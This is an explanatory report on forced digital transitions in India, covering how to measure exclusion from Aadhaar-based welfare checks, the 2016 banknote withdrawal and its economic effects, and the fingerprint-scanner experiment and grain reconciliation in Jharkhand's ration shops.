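# What forced digital transitions reveal about people excluded from AI-mediated public services

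## Forced digital transitions and how to measure who they exclude

A forced digital transition is a change that makes a digital step the only practical way to pay, prove one's identity or get a public service. It can result from a law, a deadline or the gradual disappearance of alternatives, as when shops stop taking cash. Governments have made such changes for food rations, welfare payments, health cover and pensions, often to cut fraud or cost. Some of these services are now AI-mediated, meaning that a machine-learning system checks identity, estimates what a person is eligible for or should pay, or handles the conversation with the applicant. One of the largest examples is face matching for Aadhaar, the 12-digit number that India links to each resident's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. UIDAI, the authority that runs Aadhaar, describes the face check as "AI based" and counted about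 283 million checks in November 2025, up from 120 million a year earlier.

When a digital step becomes compulsory, people keep their entitlement to a benefit but have to do more to claim it. A woman who used to collect subsidised grain by showing a paper card now needs an identity number, a ration record linked to it, a shop with a working connection and a fingerprint that the scanner accepts. If any of these is missing, she goes home without grain, even though no official has decided to refuse her.

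### The chain of requirements

A claimant must first hold the right document or device. UIDAI puts adult Aadhaar coverage at 99.9%, but *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) reviews a national survey in which homeless people, third-gender people and members of some minority religions and disadvantaged castes were less likely than average to have an Aadhaar number. Someone must then link the number to the benefit record, which Indian officials call seeding. The equipment has to connect and recognise her, and a rule, a clerk or a model has to classify her as eligible.

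When something goes wrong, correcting it may require something the affected person lacks. Muralidharan and colleagues mention a poor widow in Bihar who lost her Aadhaar card and, as a result, her benefits. Most procedures for recovering the number required a registered email address or phone number, and she had neither.

Losses along such a chain multiply. Suppose that 1,000,000 people are entitled to a benefit and that they face just three of these hurdles, with invented but unremarkable success rates:

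| Step | Share of those remaining who pass | People lost here | People left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds the ID | 97% | 30,000 | 970,000 |
| Has the ID linked to the benefit record | 95% | 48,500 | 921,500 |
| Gets a match at the scanner | 96% | 36,860 | 884,640 |

The benefit reaches 884,640 people and misses 115,360, or about 11.5%, though no single step fails more than 5% of those who reach it. An agency that monitored only its scanners would see 36,860 failures, less than a third of the total, because the other 78,500 people were excluded before a scanner could try to match them. For cash benefits, even 884,640 may be too high, since a payment can arrive in a bank account and still not reach the citizen promptly, as an article in ThePrint points out.

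### Random and concentrated failure

A monthly failure rate of 5% can mean that different people fail each month or that the same people always do. If a million people must verify their identity every month to receive a benefit, and each check has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of passing twelve in a row is 0.95 to the power of 12, or about 54%. About 46% of people therefore miss at least one month in the year, and most of them miss exactly one. If instead the same 5% fail every time, 950,000 people never have any trouble and 50,000 receive no benefits all year. Both cases have the same monthly failure rate and the same yearly total of 600,000 missed benefits.

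Many households can get through one bad month by borrowing or stretching their food, but few could do so for twelve. The remedies also differ, because a second try helps someone whose first attempt failed by chance but does little for someone whose fingerprints have worn away.

Real systems probably produce both temporary and lasting failures. At an HIV clinic in western Kenya, researchers tested a fingerprint scanner on 300 people whose prints were already in the system, and it failed to match 32 of them. According to *Implementation of Fingerprint Technology for Unique Patient Matching and Identification*, 12 of the failures came from weak finger pressure and 8 from scanner faults or poor images, problems that might go away at the next visit. The other 12 came from faded prints or scarred thumbs, which would not. The test was small, but Indian officials describe similar problems. The Ministry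 of Electronics and Information Technology's *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025) lists prints worn by old age and manual labour among the usual causes of fingerprint trouble. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026), a parliamentary committee also noted recurring failures among older people and manual labourers.

Biometrics researchers have long sorted users by how well a system matches them. In this scheme, called Doddington's zoo, the "goats" are the people the system has trouble recognising. *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) treats such differences between users as established, but *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) reports that in 12 tests on one database of iris images, the boundaries between the categories were blurred and shifted with the settings. Whether someone is a goat may therefore depend on both the person and the equipment,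 but a person who must use the same village scanner every month could still have trouble each time.

The average benefit can stay flat while some people lose theirs entirely. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, found signs of this in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. After ration shops there began checking fingerprints, the average value of the rations households received barely changed, but the share of households that received nothing appears to have risen.

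### Errors, leakage and burden

An exclusion error occurs when an entitled person is refused a benefit or does not receive it, and an inclusion error occurs when someone who is not entitled receives one. Stricter identity checks are meant to reduce inclusion errors but can add exclusion errors, a trade-off that Muralidharan and colleagues treat as the central problem in designing them. Leakage is the value of the benefits a government sends out minus the value that reaches beneficiaries. It can overlap with exclusion. If a shopkeeper sells the ration of a woman whose fingerprint did not match, her missing ration is an exclusion error and the grain also counts as leakage.

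People who do get the benefit can still pay heavily for it in time and worry. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divided this cost into learning, compliance and psychological costs. In a later book, also called *Administrative Burden*, Herd and Moynihan explain these as the costs of finding out about a service, of meeting its rules, and of the stress, stigma and loss of autonomy that come with the encounter. A survey in Rajasthan gives a sense of the compliance costs. Fewer than a quarter of beneficiaries there could authenticate at the first attempt, though about 96% managed it within four. Of those who left without rations because authentication failed, 70% had to come back the next day, sometimes with a relative. An exclusion statistic would miss nearly all of that effort. (Some economists defend hurdles on the theory that they screen out the people who need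 help least.)

### Three research designs

A digital step excludes someone if she would have received the benefit without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers have to estimate it by comparison, and few have done so. In *Digital Technology and Social Protection*, Sukhtankar (2025) searched for papers that used representative data and rigorous causal methods to study government programmes. He found ten, half of them about India.

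In a randomised rollout, a lottery decides which places get the change first, and the places still waiting serve as the comparison. Jharkhand's government introduced its fingerprint scanners this way across 132 sub-districts, 87 of them early and 45 later. Because the groups differ only by chance before the rollout, researchers can attribute a later difference to the change if it is too large to be explained by chance. They can estimate how many more people went without the service than otherwise would have, but they can't identify which individuals were affected. The randomised comparison also ends once the waiting places get their scanners.

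A lottery measures the effects of one rollout, as it was carried out. The same three researchers ran another lottery in Andhra Pradesh, where the state introduced biometric smartcards over several years and made liberal exceptions for people who could not use them. They found no evidence of exclusion there.

Difference-in-differences can estimate the effect of a change that researchers did not arrange, if it reaches some places earlier than others or hits some harder. Suppose the share of entitled people going without a benefit rises from 10% to 16% in a district that has switched to digital checks, and from 10% to 12% in a district that has not. The estimated effect is the first rise minus the second, or 4 percentage points. This is right only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both districts without the switch. Researchers cannot prove this, but they can make it more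 plausible by showing that the districts followed similar trends beforehand. The subtraction also removes anything that affected both districts equally, so for a shock that hits a whole country at once, the method estimates the extra harm in the worse-hit places and may miss much of the national total.

The economist Prabhat Barnwal applied this approach to India's cooking-gas subsidy, which the government moved to Aadhaar-based bank transfers in six phases across 89 districts before unexpectedly reversing the change. Purchases of subsidised gas by eligible households fell by 11–14% under the new system and recovered when it ended. Black-market prices also fell after the reversal, which suggests that the reform had reduced the illegal supply. Muralidharan and colleagues find this compelling evidence of reduced leakage. But Barnwal had no records of what households received to match against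 the sales data, so they cannot rule out that some genuine households also went without.

Often the only evidence available is a before-and-after count with no comparison group, which is weak evidence of cause. A good count can show how many people lost a benefit, how fast, and sometimes which rule removed them, but not how many would have lost it anyway. That number may be large. In a 2019 survey that Muralidharan and colleagues review, Aadhaar problems kept 1.5% of people from their rations, while other problems kept out 3.2%. In the rural jobs programme the figures were 1% and 31%, so blaming Aadhaar for every excluded worker would have been wrong in nearly all cases.

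Researchers can improve on a bare count by projecting the earlier trend forward and measuring how far the actual results differ from it. Muralidharan and colleagues had to do this for a later stage of the Jharkhand reform because it began everywhere in the same month. They assumed a straight-line trend based on six months of earlier data, which they acknowledged was a strong assumption. As a check, they looked at salt, sugar and kerosene, which the same shops sold but that stage of the reform did not cover.

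### Why official counts do not measure exclusion

Governments mostly publish how many checks people have completed and how many names have come off the rolls. In August 2025 an Indian member of parliament asked whether any survey had found out how many genuine beneficiaries lost benefits because biometric verification failed. The minister's written answer gave the number of Aadhaar numbers issued (about 1.42 billion) and of authentications carried out (more than 130 billion), listed other ways to verify identity, and cited no survey. By March 2026 authentications had passed 170 billion, the same ministry reported in *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication* (2026). It added that UIDAI keeps no information on the purpose of any check, so the total cannot be broken down into rations, pensions and bank accounts. The total also counts repeat checks by the same person and leaves out anyone without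 an Aadhaar number.

Failure rates are more informative, though they too usually count checks rather than people. In 2018, UIDAI's chief executive told India's Supreme Court that authentication for government services failed 12% of the time, according to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent*. We can't calculate how many people went without services from that rate unless we know who succeeded on a later attempt.

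Falling spending is just as ambiguous. Suppose a government sends out 100 tonnes of grain and 80 reach beneficiaries, so leakage is 20. After a reform, it sends 85. If beneficiaries still get 80, leakage has dropped to 5 and the reform is a success. If they now get 65, leakage is still 20 and beneficiaries have lost all of the 15 tonnes the government saved. The government's accounts are the same in both cases, and Sukhtankar calls it a common error to read the drop in transfers as a saving. Unchanged spending can also be mistaken for a lack of improvement. When Andhra Pradesh introduced its smartcards, spending on the rural jobs programme did not change, but leakage fell by 41% because workers received more of the money the state was already paying out.

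Caseloads have the same problem. Indian states removed 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025, and the parliamentary committee counted this as better targeting. Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* (2025) reports that the government attributed the 24.9 million deletions since 2020 mostly to duplicate or ineligible cards, deaths, permanent migration and mismatches in eKYC, the electronic identity check that cardholders must complete. The government also said it had received no complaints of wrongful deletion. Many of the deletions were surely correct, but the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution has told parliament that it holds no data on cards cancelled because of eKYC. The absence of complaints is weak evidence because, as Muralidharan and colleagues report, people rarely use the ration system's complaint procedures and generally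 think them ineffective.

Since July 2025, repeated failed checks can lead to the loss of a ration card. SCC Online's *TPDS Amendment Order 2025* (2025) summarises a central government order that requires states to temporarily disable any card unused for six months. In Kerala, about 1.8 million people do not collect their ration in an average month. According to Kerala Kaumudi's *17.85 lakh ration cardholders in Kerala may stop receiving food grains*, the rule is meant to find people there who took out cards mainly to qualify for other schemes. Some of the 1.8 million no doubt fit that description. Others may have stopped going to the shop because the scanner kept rejecting them. Records of uncollected grain look the same for both groups, so somebody has to ask people why they stopped collecting.

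## India withdraws most of its banknotes, 2016

At 8:15 pm on 8 November 2016, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced on television that the country's two largest banknotes would stop being legal tender at midnight. The notes, worth 500 and 1,000 rupees (about $7.50 and $15), made up 86% of the cash in circulation. People had until the end of the year to take them to a bank, and new 500 and 2,000 rupee notes would replace them.

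In a notice issued the same day, *Withdrawal of Legal Tender Status for ₹ 500 and ₹ 1000 Notes* (2016), the Reserve Bank of India said the withdrawal was meant to combat counterfeiting, "black money" hoarded in cash, and terrorist funding, not to promote digital payment. *Was India's Demonetization Redistributive?* (Chanda and Cook, 2020) points out that Modi's speech did not mention traceable payments either, and officials added that reason later. But the rules restricted cash but not electronic payment, so for a few months the withdrawal worked as a forced digital transition for anyone who could not get enough of the remaining notes.

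### The rules and the shortage

The Reserve Bank of India's *Withdrawal of Legal Tender Character of existing ₹ 500/- and ₹ 1000/-* (2016), a circular to banks, gave the details. Banks stayed closed to the public on 9 November and ATMs for two days. After that, customers could deposit any amount of old notes, or up to 50,000 rupees if the identity paperwork on their account was incomplete. But they could withdraw only 10,000 rupees a day at the counter, up to 20,000 a week, and 2,000 a day from an ATM. Cheques, cards, mobile wallets and electronic transfers had no limit.

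People without a bank account relied on a rule that let anyone with proof of identity swap up to 4,000 rupees of old notes over the counter. The government raised the limit to 4,500 rupees and then cut it to 2,000, according to Costa, Pisu and Shreeti (2022) in *Short Term Cost of Cash and Mobile Financial Services*. It ended the swaps from 25 November, after 15 days, as Tax Heal's *No Exchange of Old Bank Notes w.e.f 25.11.2016* records. While the swaps lasted, some overstretched branches discouraged people who were not their customers, although no rule required this, Karmakar and Narayanan (2019) write in *Do households care about cash?* Once the swaps ended, someone without an account had to open one or find an account holder willing to deposit the notes for them.

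New notes arrived slowly because the government had printed few in advance to keep the plan secret, and the presses could not catch up. *Cash and the Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) calculates that usable currency fell by 75% overnight. The median district had 42% of its earlier cash in December and 83% in March, and did not fully recover until June. Many ATMs also went out of service until technicians could adjust them for the new notes. Too many of the new notes were worth 2,000 rupees, which made them awkward for small purchases because the average city dweller had spent about that much a month in 2011–12.

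### From banknote deliveries to lost output

The withdrawal hit the whole country at once, so researchers had no unaffected region to compare with. National statistics were little help. India's informal sector employs about 81% of workers and produces about 44% of output, but statisticians estimate its quarterly growth mostly from formal-sector data. If shoppers switched from a street vendor to a supermarket that took cards, official GDP could have risen. The government's chief economist wrote that recorded growth would understate the impact.

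Chodorow-Reich and colleagues got around this by using the uneven delivery of new notes. All of them passed through about 4,000 "currency chests", which are warehouses inside commercial banks, and the researchers had each chest's daily accounts. For each district they divided the cash people could still use, meaning new notes plus the old small ones, by all the cash there before the announcement. Suppose a district had 100 million rupees, 89 million of it in the banned notes, and had received 31 million in new notes by December. It could then use 42 million, or 42%, the same as the actual median. At the 90th percentile a district had 70% of its earlier cash, and at the 10th only 22%. (The article's text says 33%, but its table and the gap of roughly 50 points that it reports between the two districts both fit 22%.)

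This comparison is fair only if the Reserve Bank did not send more notes to places that were going to do better anyway. It probably did not, because few officials knew of the plan, the bank could not have known exactly where the old notes were, and it started adjusting deliveries to local demand only in early 2017. Before November, the districts that would later run short showed the same trends as the others in ATM withdrawals, employment and night lights. Nationwide events such as the rise in oil prices cancel out, as in any difference-in-differences comparison.

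The researchers first checked that the measure picked up a real shortage. ATM withdrawals fell about 30% further in the district at the 10th percentile than in the one at the 90th. They then looked at two measures of economic activity that include informal work. In a private household survey of about 110,000 adults a month, the share of people with jobs fell roughly 4% further in the district with less cash. The survey counts anyone with a business in operation as employed, so this drop would not include a vendor who had no customers all day. The amount of artificial light that satellites recorded at night fell roughly 14% further. Earlier research across 188 countries suggests that output changes by about 0.3% for each 1% change in night light, which also implies an output gap of about 4%.

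Card and e-wallet payments grew faster in the harder-hit districts, while cash withdrawals fell. A slump alone should have reduced all kinds of payment, so these data help to rule out that explanation. Bank lending also weakened in those districts, even though their banks had taken in many new deposits, which suggests that businesses wanted to borrow less.

To get a national figure, the researchers used these relationships to estimate how much each district lost compared with having no shortage. They estimated that employment in the median district was about 3% lower than it would have been. Across all districts, they estimated that employment fell by 3.3 percentage points and night light by 12. The fall in night light corresponds to a 3.6-point fall in output, which they rounded to a loss of at least 3 points in November and December. This averages to 2 points over the quarter because October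 was normal. Bank credit also fell by at least 2 points.

The researchers call this estimate a lower bound because districts trade with each other. If a tailor in a well-supplied district loses customers in one that has run out of cash, the tailor's district slows down too, so the difference between the two districts understates the damage. The bound applies only to the cash shortage. The method would not detect a nationwide loss of confidence, or a nationwide gain from businesses moving into the formal economy. The estimate also involves some extrapolation, because almost every district lost a lot of cash and there were hardly any unaffected ones for comparison. When the researchers assumed that losing less than 10% of cash does no harm, the estimated fall in employment was still 3 points.

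The differences between districts lasted into spring 2017 and then disappeared as new notes arrived. I think this is convincing evidence that the shortage did real but temporary damage. Output fell far less than cash did. People found ways around the shortage, such as paying by card, buying on credit from shopkeepers, and using old notes with traders who still took them.

### Who bore the shock

District averages don't show whose income fell. Karmakar and Narayanan examined this using a panel of about 100,000 households, 17% of which had no member with a bank account. They compared those households with the rest, month by month, and sorted them into quartiles by the physical assets they owned.

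In December 2016, unbanked households' spending fell by about 3% in the poorest quarter and 7% in the wealthiest, relative to households with accounts. Their income fell by more than 2% and more than 5%, respectively. Losses were larger among the wealthiest partly because they often ran businesses that dealt in cash, and business owners lost the most of any occupation. Recovery began in January. Over the four months from November to February, unbanked households spent slightly more than the comparison would predict, perhaps because some hurried to use up their old notes.

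The evidence is weaker than the size of the panel suggests. Unbanked households had already lost ground to households with accounts in October, before the announcement, so the two groups were not on parallel paths. The results also differ in another version of *Do households care about cash?*, where income dipped slightly in November and not in December, though spending still fell in December. Because households with accounts suffered too, the comparison measures only the extra harm from not having one.

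More households also borrowed after the withdrawal, mainly to pay for everyday consumption. Moneylenders and shops provided much of the credit. The survey recorded whether a household owed money but not how much, so we don't know how heavy the debts were or how long they lasted.

Daily-wage workers reported much larger losses. In a survey of casual labourers around Ranchi, the capital of Jharkhand, workers reported an average of 18 days of work a month before the withdrawal and 11 after it, according to The Wire's *Work in the Times of Demonetisation*. Monthly income fell by about 36%. Women lost 44% of their working days and men 37%. The survey relied on workers' memories in one area and had no comparison group, and casual work also varies with the season. The figures make it plausible that day labourers lost far more than the national average, but a seven-point gap in a local survey is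 weak evidence that women in general fared worse than men.

The evidence on rural districts is mixed. The cash shortage was no worse where farming made up more of the economy, and Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that densely populated districts tended to get their new notes more slowly. Rural people may still have had fewer ways to cope. After reports of fraud at some district cooperative banks, the government barred these banks, on which many farmers rely, from accepting old notes. Chanda and Cook describe a study by Beyer and colleagues that found night lights grew more slowly that quarter in districts with less banking, fewer wage earners and smaller urban populations.

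But Chanda and Cook's results suggest that poorer districts ended up better off. They compared districts by how much bank deposits grew while people were handing in their notes. Deposits grew most in poorer districts. Those districts were dimmer in November and December, but they more than made up for it by brightening from January 2017 to April 2018. In a separate panel of almost 145,000 households, the income and spending of the poorest fifth also grew faster than those of the richest.

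Their explanation is that people laundered undeclared cash by paying others, including poor account holders, to deposit it for them. They calculate that the transfer could have been worth about 0.4% of GDP if 10% of the laundered money changed hands this way. That is possible, but they could not identify anyone who received such a payment. Poorer districts may also have brightened for other reasons. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues left Uttar Pradesh, a large and poor state, out of their main night-light estimates because its lights grew implausibly fast in early 2017. The government may have been speeding up electrification there before a state election. The household survey does not have this problem, so I would not dismiss the result. But it is compatible with severe hardship in the first two months, and an average gain among the poor would not compensate a labourer who had lost his wages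 and had no account to use for such deposits.

Indian newspapers also reported deaths among people queuing at banks. These press counts can't show how many of those people would otherwise have lived. Ajit Ranade argues in *Demonetisation At Ten And The Reckoning That Is Still Owed* (2026) that, ten years later, India still has no comprehensive assessment of the economic and social harm.

### Who switched to digital payment

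Between October and December 2016, ATM withdrawals halved, e-wallet payments doubled and card payments in shops rose about sixfold. Several studies have found that part of this increase lasted.

Agarwal, Kulkarni and Ritadhi (2023), in *Cash Is King*, studied payments with RuPay debit cards, a domestic brand that the central bank promoted partly for poorer and rural customers. They compared postal areas at different distances from the nearest currency chest, assuming that new notes took longer to reach more distant areas. Over the first three quarters, each extra kilometre cut ATM withdrawals by 0.4% and raised card payments by 0.6%. Over six quarters, by which time cash had returned, the effect on card payments grew to 1.3% per kilometre. They estimate that card payments rose by 12% overall in areas short of cash.

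This happened only in areas that already had relatively many card terminals and bank branches. Shops did not install more terminals in response to the shortage. The researchers had no data on who obtained a debit card, but new credit cards went only to households that already had products such as life insurance or retirement savings. Most of the lasting growth therefore seems to have come from people who already had the means to pay by card and now used them more. (Areas with good infrastructure but fewer newspaper readers and television viewers took about six months longer to switch.)

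Costa and colleagues found a broader but smaller effect on mobile payments. They used yearly surveys of about 45,000 households to compare people who lived far from a bank branch with people who lived near one. Those who lived far away became 2.9% more likely to make transactions by phone in 2016, 1.3% in 2017 and 2.6% in 2018. The effect was almost twice as large for women as for men, though less precisely estimated. These modest effects are some evidence that the shock drew in people whom banks served poorly. However, the surveys interviewed different people each year, so they cannot show whether the same individuals kept paying by phone.

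Supermarket customers switched more readily. In *Digital Payments and Consumption* (2021), Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues analysed purchases at 171 stores of one chain. The share of payment in cash fell from 72% in October to about 52% in November. For every 10 percentage points higher a customer's cash share had been beforehand, their digital share rose by a further 3.4 points and their monthly spending by a further 3%. Spending was still higher in September 2017, when the data end. Customers who had spent least switched the most, and cash-reliant customers in general moved to more expensive products.

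That increase in spending may not be good for the customers. The effect was only a fifth as large at an online grocer, where even cash customers hand over no money when they order. The researchers conclude that people spend more by card because they notice the cost less, and warn that this could lead to overspending. Everyone in the study already shopped at a supermarket whose tills took cards, so we can learn little from it about a labourer who bought vegetables from a stall.

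*Understanding the Impact of Demonetization on Bank Account Holders* (2018) is more relevant to poorer households. Researchers surveyed low-income families on the edges of towns in four states, in three rounds between April 2017 and February 2018. All of them had bank accounts and so counted as financially included, but the study found no lasting change in their use of digital payments. This was partly because they knew little about the products and partly because those who had heard of them often couldn't use them. The first round took place five months after the announcement, so the study could have missed a brief switch to digital payments in the worst weeks.

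India's phone-payment system, UPI, handled 17.8 million transactions in the fiscal year of the withdrawal and 241.6 billion in the year to March 2026, according to Business Standard's *Currency in Circulation* (2026). Nearly all of that growth came after the cash shortage had ended, so the shortage can directly explain at most a small part of it. Cash fell from 12.1% of GDP before the withdrawal to 8.7% in the year it took place, but has since returned to about 12%. Business Standard's *Ten years after demonetisation, puzzles persist between cash and clicks* (2026) puts digital methods at over 98% of payments, but that share presumably leaves out ordinary cash purchases, which nobody records.

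The government also made little progress toward its declared aims. About 99% of the old notes came back to the banks, so the withdrawal destroyed almost none of the hoarded cash. Tax revenue outgrew GDP by 8.1 percentage points in the following fiscal year, slightly less than the 2000s average of 8.3 points. Banks now detect about 70% fewer fake notes than in the year of the withdrawal, although the latest count was the highest in four years.

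### Which relief measures helped

The government softened the rules repeatedly. The table counts days from the announcement.

| Measure | When it applied | Who could use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swapping old notes at a bank counter | Days 2 to 16 | Anyone with proof of identity |
| Old notes accepted for fuel | Until day 24 | People buying fuel |
| No highway tolls | Until day 24 | Road users |
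| Old notes accepted for electricity and other utility bills | First few days to day 37 | Households with bills to pay |
| Old notes accepted for seed | From day 13 | Farmers near a government outlet or agricultural university |
| End of limits on withdrawing cash | Day 83 | Bank customers |

No study has isolated the effect of any one of these measures, so we have to judge them mostly by whom they could reach. The counter swaps were the most useful to people without accounts because they provided notes that any shop would take. They were also the first of these measures to end, three weeks before the exemption for utility bills. The exemptions for fuel and bills let people spend old notes, but households still could not use those notes to buy vegetables or pay a labourer. Farmers waited almost two weeks for the seed exemption, in the middle of the winter sowing season. The central bank also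 relaxed the withdrawal limits for weddings, but this helped only families with money in the bank.

Frequent changes made the relief harder to use. The Reserve Bank issued 21 press releases on rule changes in November alone, and Chodorow-Reich and colleagues cite research that found widespread confusion about the limits. Officials waived the fees on card payments soon after the announcement, but this could help only at shops with terminals.

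Shopkeepers' credit probably helped poor households more than any of the official exemptions. Customers could get it immediately and without documents, though it left them in debt. The losses faded as new notes reached the districts. The government could have avoided much of the harm by printing replacements before withdrawing the old notes, but the plan would have been less secret.

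## Fingerprint checks in Jharkhand's ration shops, 2016–2018

Three months before the banknote withdrawal, Jharkhand's state government began putting fingerprint scanners in its ration shops. Households that could not pass the fingerprint check went without rationed food. Researchers could study the scanners more closely than the cash shortage that followed the withdrawal, because the state let them choose at random which places got the scanners first.

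The shops belong to India's Public Distribution System, which sells subsidised grain to about 800 million people. Most cardholders can buy 5 kg per person each month at 80–90% below the market price. Including small amounts of sugar, salt and kerosene, a full ration in Jharkhand was worth 595 rupees a month to the average household, about 14% of the rural poverty line for a family of that size.

Licensed dealers run the shops, and they can make several times as much by selling the grain elsewhere. They can steal it in two ways. In identity fraud, a dealer records a sale to someone who does not exist, or who exists but never got the grain. In quantity fraud, he gives a real customer less than her entitlement, a practice that people in Jharkhand call *katauti*. A fingerprint check makes identity fraud harder, but it doesn't measure how much grain a customer receives.

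Theft of ration grain had already fallen a long way without fingerprint checks. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, economists who have surveyed the ration system for years, report that 80–85% of Jharkhand's ration grain went missing in the early 2000s, 44% in 2011–12, and about 20% by early 2017 in areas that had no scanners yet. They credit wider coverage, computerised records, public audits and better knowledge of entitlements. These reforms made theft harder and also helped people claim their rations.

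### What changed at the counter

Under the old system, any member of the household could collect the ration by showing a paper card. Neighbours sometimes collected it for them. The dealer recorded the sale in a ledger that officials rarely audited.

From August 2016, the ration dealer typed the number of the household's ration card into a machine, which listed the members whose Aadhaar numbers were linked to the card. He selected the person in front of him, and she put a finger on the scanner. If three attempts failed and she had a phone, she could ask for a one-time password by text message. After a match, the machine displayed what the household could buy, printed a receipt and read the sale aloud in Hindi. Customers often reported getting no receipt and hearing nothing (dealers could turn the volume down).

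In 81% of shops, the machine checked the fingerprint against the central database over the internet. In 15% it worked offline, storing the print without checking it, and in the other 4% it switched between the two modes depending on the signal.

A household with no linked number had nobody on the list to select, and the password did not help because it came after the scan. Dealers could not link the numbers themselves, so someone from the household had to go to a special camp or a government office. The state went ahead with the checks once just over three-quarters of cards had at least one linked number, and it gave dealers no workable way to serve the rest by hand.

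### The experiment

Muralidharan and colleagues ran their lottery across 132 sub-districts in ten districts picked at random from 17. Their sample represents 15.1 million beneficiaries. In each sub-district they chose three shops, and ten households from each shop's official list. They surveyed a panel of 3,840 beneficiaries once before the rollout and three times after it. They compared what people reported receiving with official records of what the government had sent to the shops.

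The state followed the lottery. In early 2017, 91% of households in the early areas said their dealer was using a scanner, compared with 6% in the areas due to start later.

The researchers measured theft without scanners in the areas still waiting for them. About 15% of households there got nothing in a typical month, while those that got anything received 94% of their entitlement on average. Most of the missing grain belonged to real families who wanted it. Fake cardholders were rare; the researchers tried to find every household in the sample, confirmed that 1.5% did not exist, and could not determine whether another 1.5% did. Of the real households that never collected a ration, only 1% said they had not tried because they did not need it.

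Scanners alone did not reduce leakage, which is unsurprising because the government kept sending each shop its full quota whatever the machine recorded. The estimated change was a small increase, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 2% of the value sent. The average value of the rations people received and two standard measures of how well households ate also changed little.

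The fingerprint scanners made collecting a ration more expensive. In areas still waiting for the scanners, it cost a household about 41 rupees a month in fares and lost time, and the scanners added 7 rupees, or 17%. Wasted trips doubled, from roughly one every eight months to one every four. Households also found it harder to send whoever could most easily be spared from work. The machines cost the state another 6 rupees per ration card each month.

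The share of households that received nothing rose by an estimated 2.4 percentage points. If the rise was the same in all the areas that had scanners at that stage, nearly 300,000 people were cut off. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from just below zero to about 5 points, and the upper end would mean more than 600,000 people cut off.

The evidence is much firmer for the 23% of households that had no linked Aadhaar number before the rollout. Among them, the share who got nothing rose by 10 percentage points, from about 15% to 25%. That equals 2.3 points across all households, so this group accounts for essentially the whole overall increase. The value of its rations fell by 49 rupees a month, or 12.6% of what unlinked households in the waiting areas received. Unlinked households were also poorer, less educated and less likely to be upper caste.

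Muralidharan and colleagues found that areas with weak signals did no worse than others, although many critics had expected poor internet connections to be the main problem. Nazar Khalid, for example, argued in r.i.c.e.'s *Aadhaar, biometrics, and the PDS in Jharkhand* that the machine, remote servers, fingerprint reader and connection all had to work at once, and that failure rates were considerable even in the relatively well-connected district of Ranchi. The state had set some machines to work offline, which may have helped areas with weak signals. A dropped connection might also mean a second trip for a household, whereas a missing Aadhaar link could deprive it of its ration every month until someone fixed the record.

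Some early reports from Ranchi were more alarming than the experiment. The district got its scanners first, so it was not part of the lottery. Cardholders there received only 49% of their entitlement in the early days of compulsory checks, according to Drèze's analysis of government data, reported by Scroll.in. An article published by AIDWA, a women's organisation that campaigned against the checks, says the system took about four months to settle, and about 20% of cardholders still could not buy their rations each month after that. It extrapolated this to a million families across Jharkhand. But about 15% of households were getting nothing in areas without scanners, so most of that million might have gone without anyway. The same article gives a rate of 36–37% in 18 villages with compulsory checks. That is too high to dismiss in the same way, but there was no comparison group to show how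 much of it the scanners caused.

### Reconciliation

In July 2017, the state began using the sales records to decide how much rice and wheat to send each shop. Until then, a shop whose customers were entitled to 1,000 kg a month received 1,000 kg, however little it had handed out the month before. Under the new rule, called reconciliation, officials calculated how much grain each dealer should still have in stock and sent only the additional amount he needed.

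Suppose customers collect only 850 kg a month. After eight months of full deliveries, the records show 1,200 kg left over. The state sends nothing in the first month, since the dealer can serve everyone from his stock. He hands out 850 kg and has 350 kg left, so the state sends 650 kg in the second month to bring his stock to 1,000 kg, and 850 kg a month from then on. Customers lose nothing, and the dealer can no longer sell 150 kg on the side each month.

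The plan fails if the dealer no longer has the 1,200 kg. Many dealers had sold at least part of their surplus, some of the grain may have spoiled, and Muralidharan and colleagues heard of no dealer who had bought more to replace it. The state nevertheless calculated each shop's surplus from the day the shop started using its scanner. In the areas that had been first in the lottery, this covered eleven months of sales and came to an average of 7,715 kg per shop, about a month's supply. In the later areas, it covered two months and averaged 3,346 kg.

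The table gives the effects that Muralidharan and colleagues estimated, in rupees per ration card per month.

| Effect of reconciliation | Scanners for 11 months | Scanners for 2 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in value the government sent, first month | 182 (37%) | 92 (19%) |
| Part of that fall borne by beneficiaries | 62 (34%) | 20 (22%) |
| Rise in share of beneficiaries who got nothing, first month | 13 points | 4.3 points |
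| Average fall in value sent over four months | 86 (17%) | 46 (9%) |
| Share of that fall borne by beneficiaries | 49% | 34% |

These estimates depend on projecting the earlier trend forward, but two results make them credible. Salt, sugar and kerosene showed no comparable drop, and the fall in grain was about twice as large in the areas where the records went back further. Those areas were chosen by lottery, so this difference is experimental evidence.

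Dealers passed the loss on to customers in several ways. Some told customers that no grain had arrived that month. Drèze and colleagues describe others who took larger cuts from each ration or took fingerprints without giving any grain. A dealer could also tell a customer that her print had failed when it had matched.

Reconciliation also discouraged dealers from giving grain to people whose fingerprints would not scan, which was the only informal way around the scanners that remained. Before July 2017, a dealer could give rice to a widow whose worn fingers would not scan and still receive a full delivery the next time. Afterwards, the state would count any grain he handed out without a scan as still in his stock and deduct it from what it sent him.

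Customers had a reason to sign for grain they had not received, because the more they acknowledged one month, the more the shop would get the next. When Muralidharan and colleagues matched the digital logs to their survey, households systematically reported receiving less grain than the logs showed, so a fingerprint was good evidence that someone had come to the shop but poor evidence of how much grain they took home.

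In the first month, reconciliation left about 1.7 million more people without rations, or 1.2 million if the districts outside the experiment got their scanners late rather than early. Adding the people cut off by the scanners alone gives the study's overall estimate of 1.5–2 million who lost access at some point.

Dealers and customers complained, and the state granted so many exemptions that the rule had little force by October. The state suspended reconciliation in November, after four months, and did not bring it back until August 2018.

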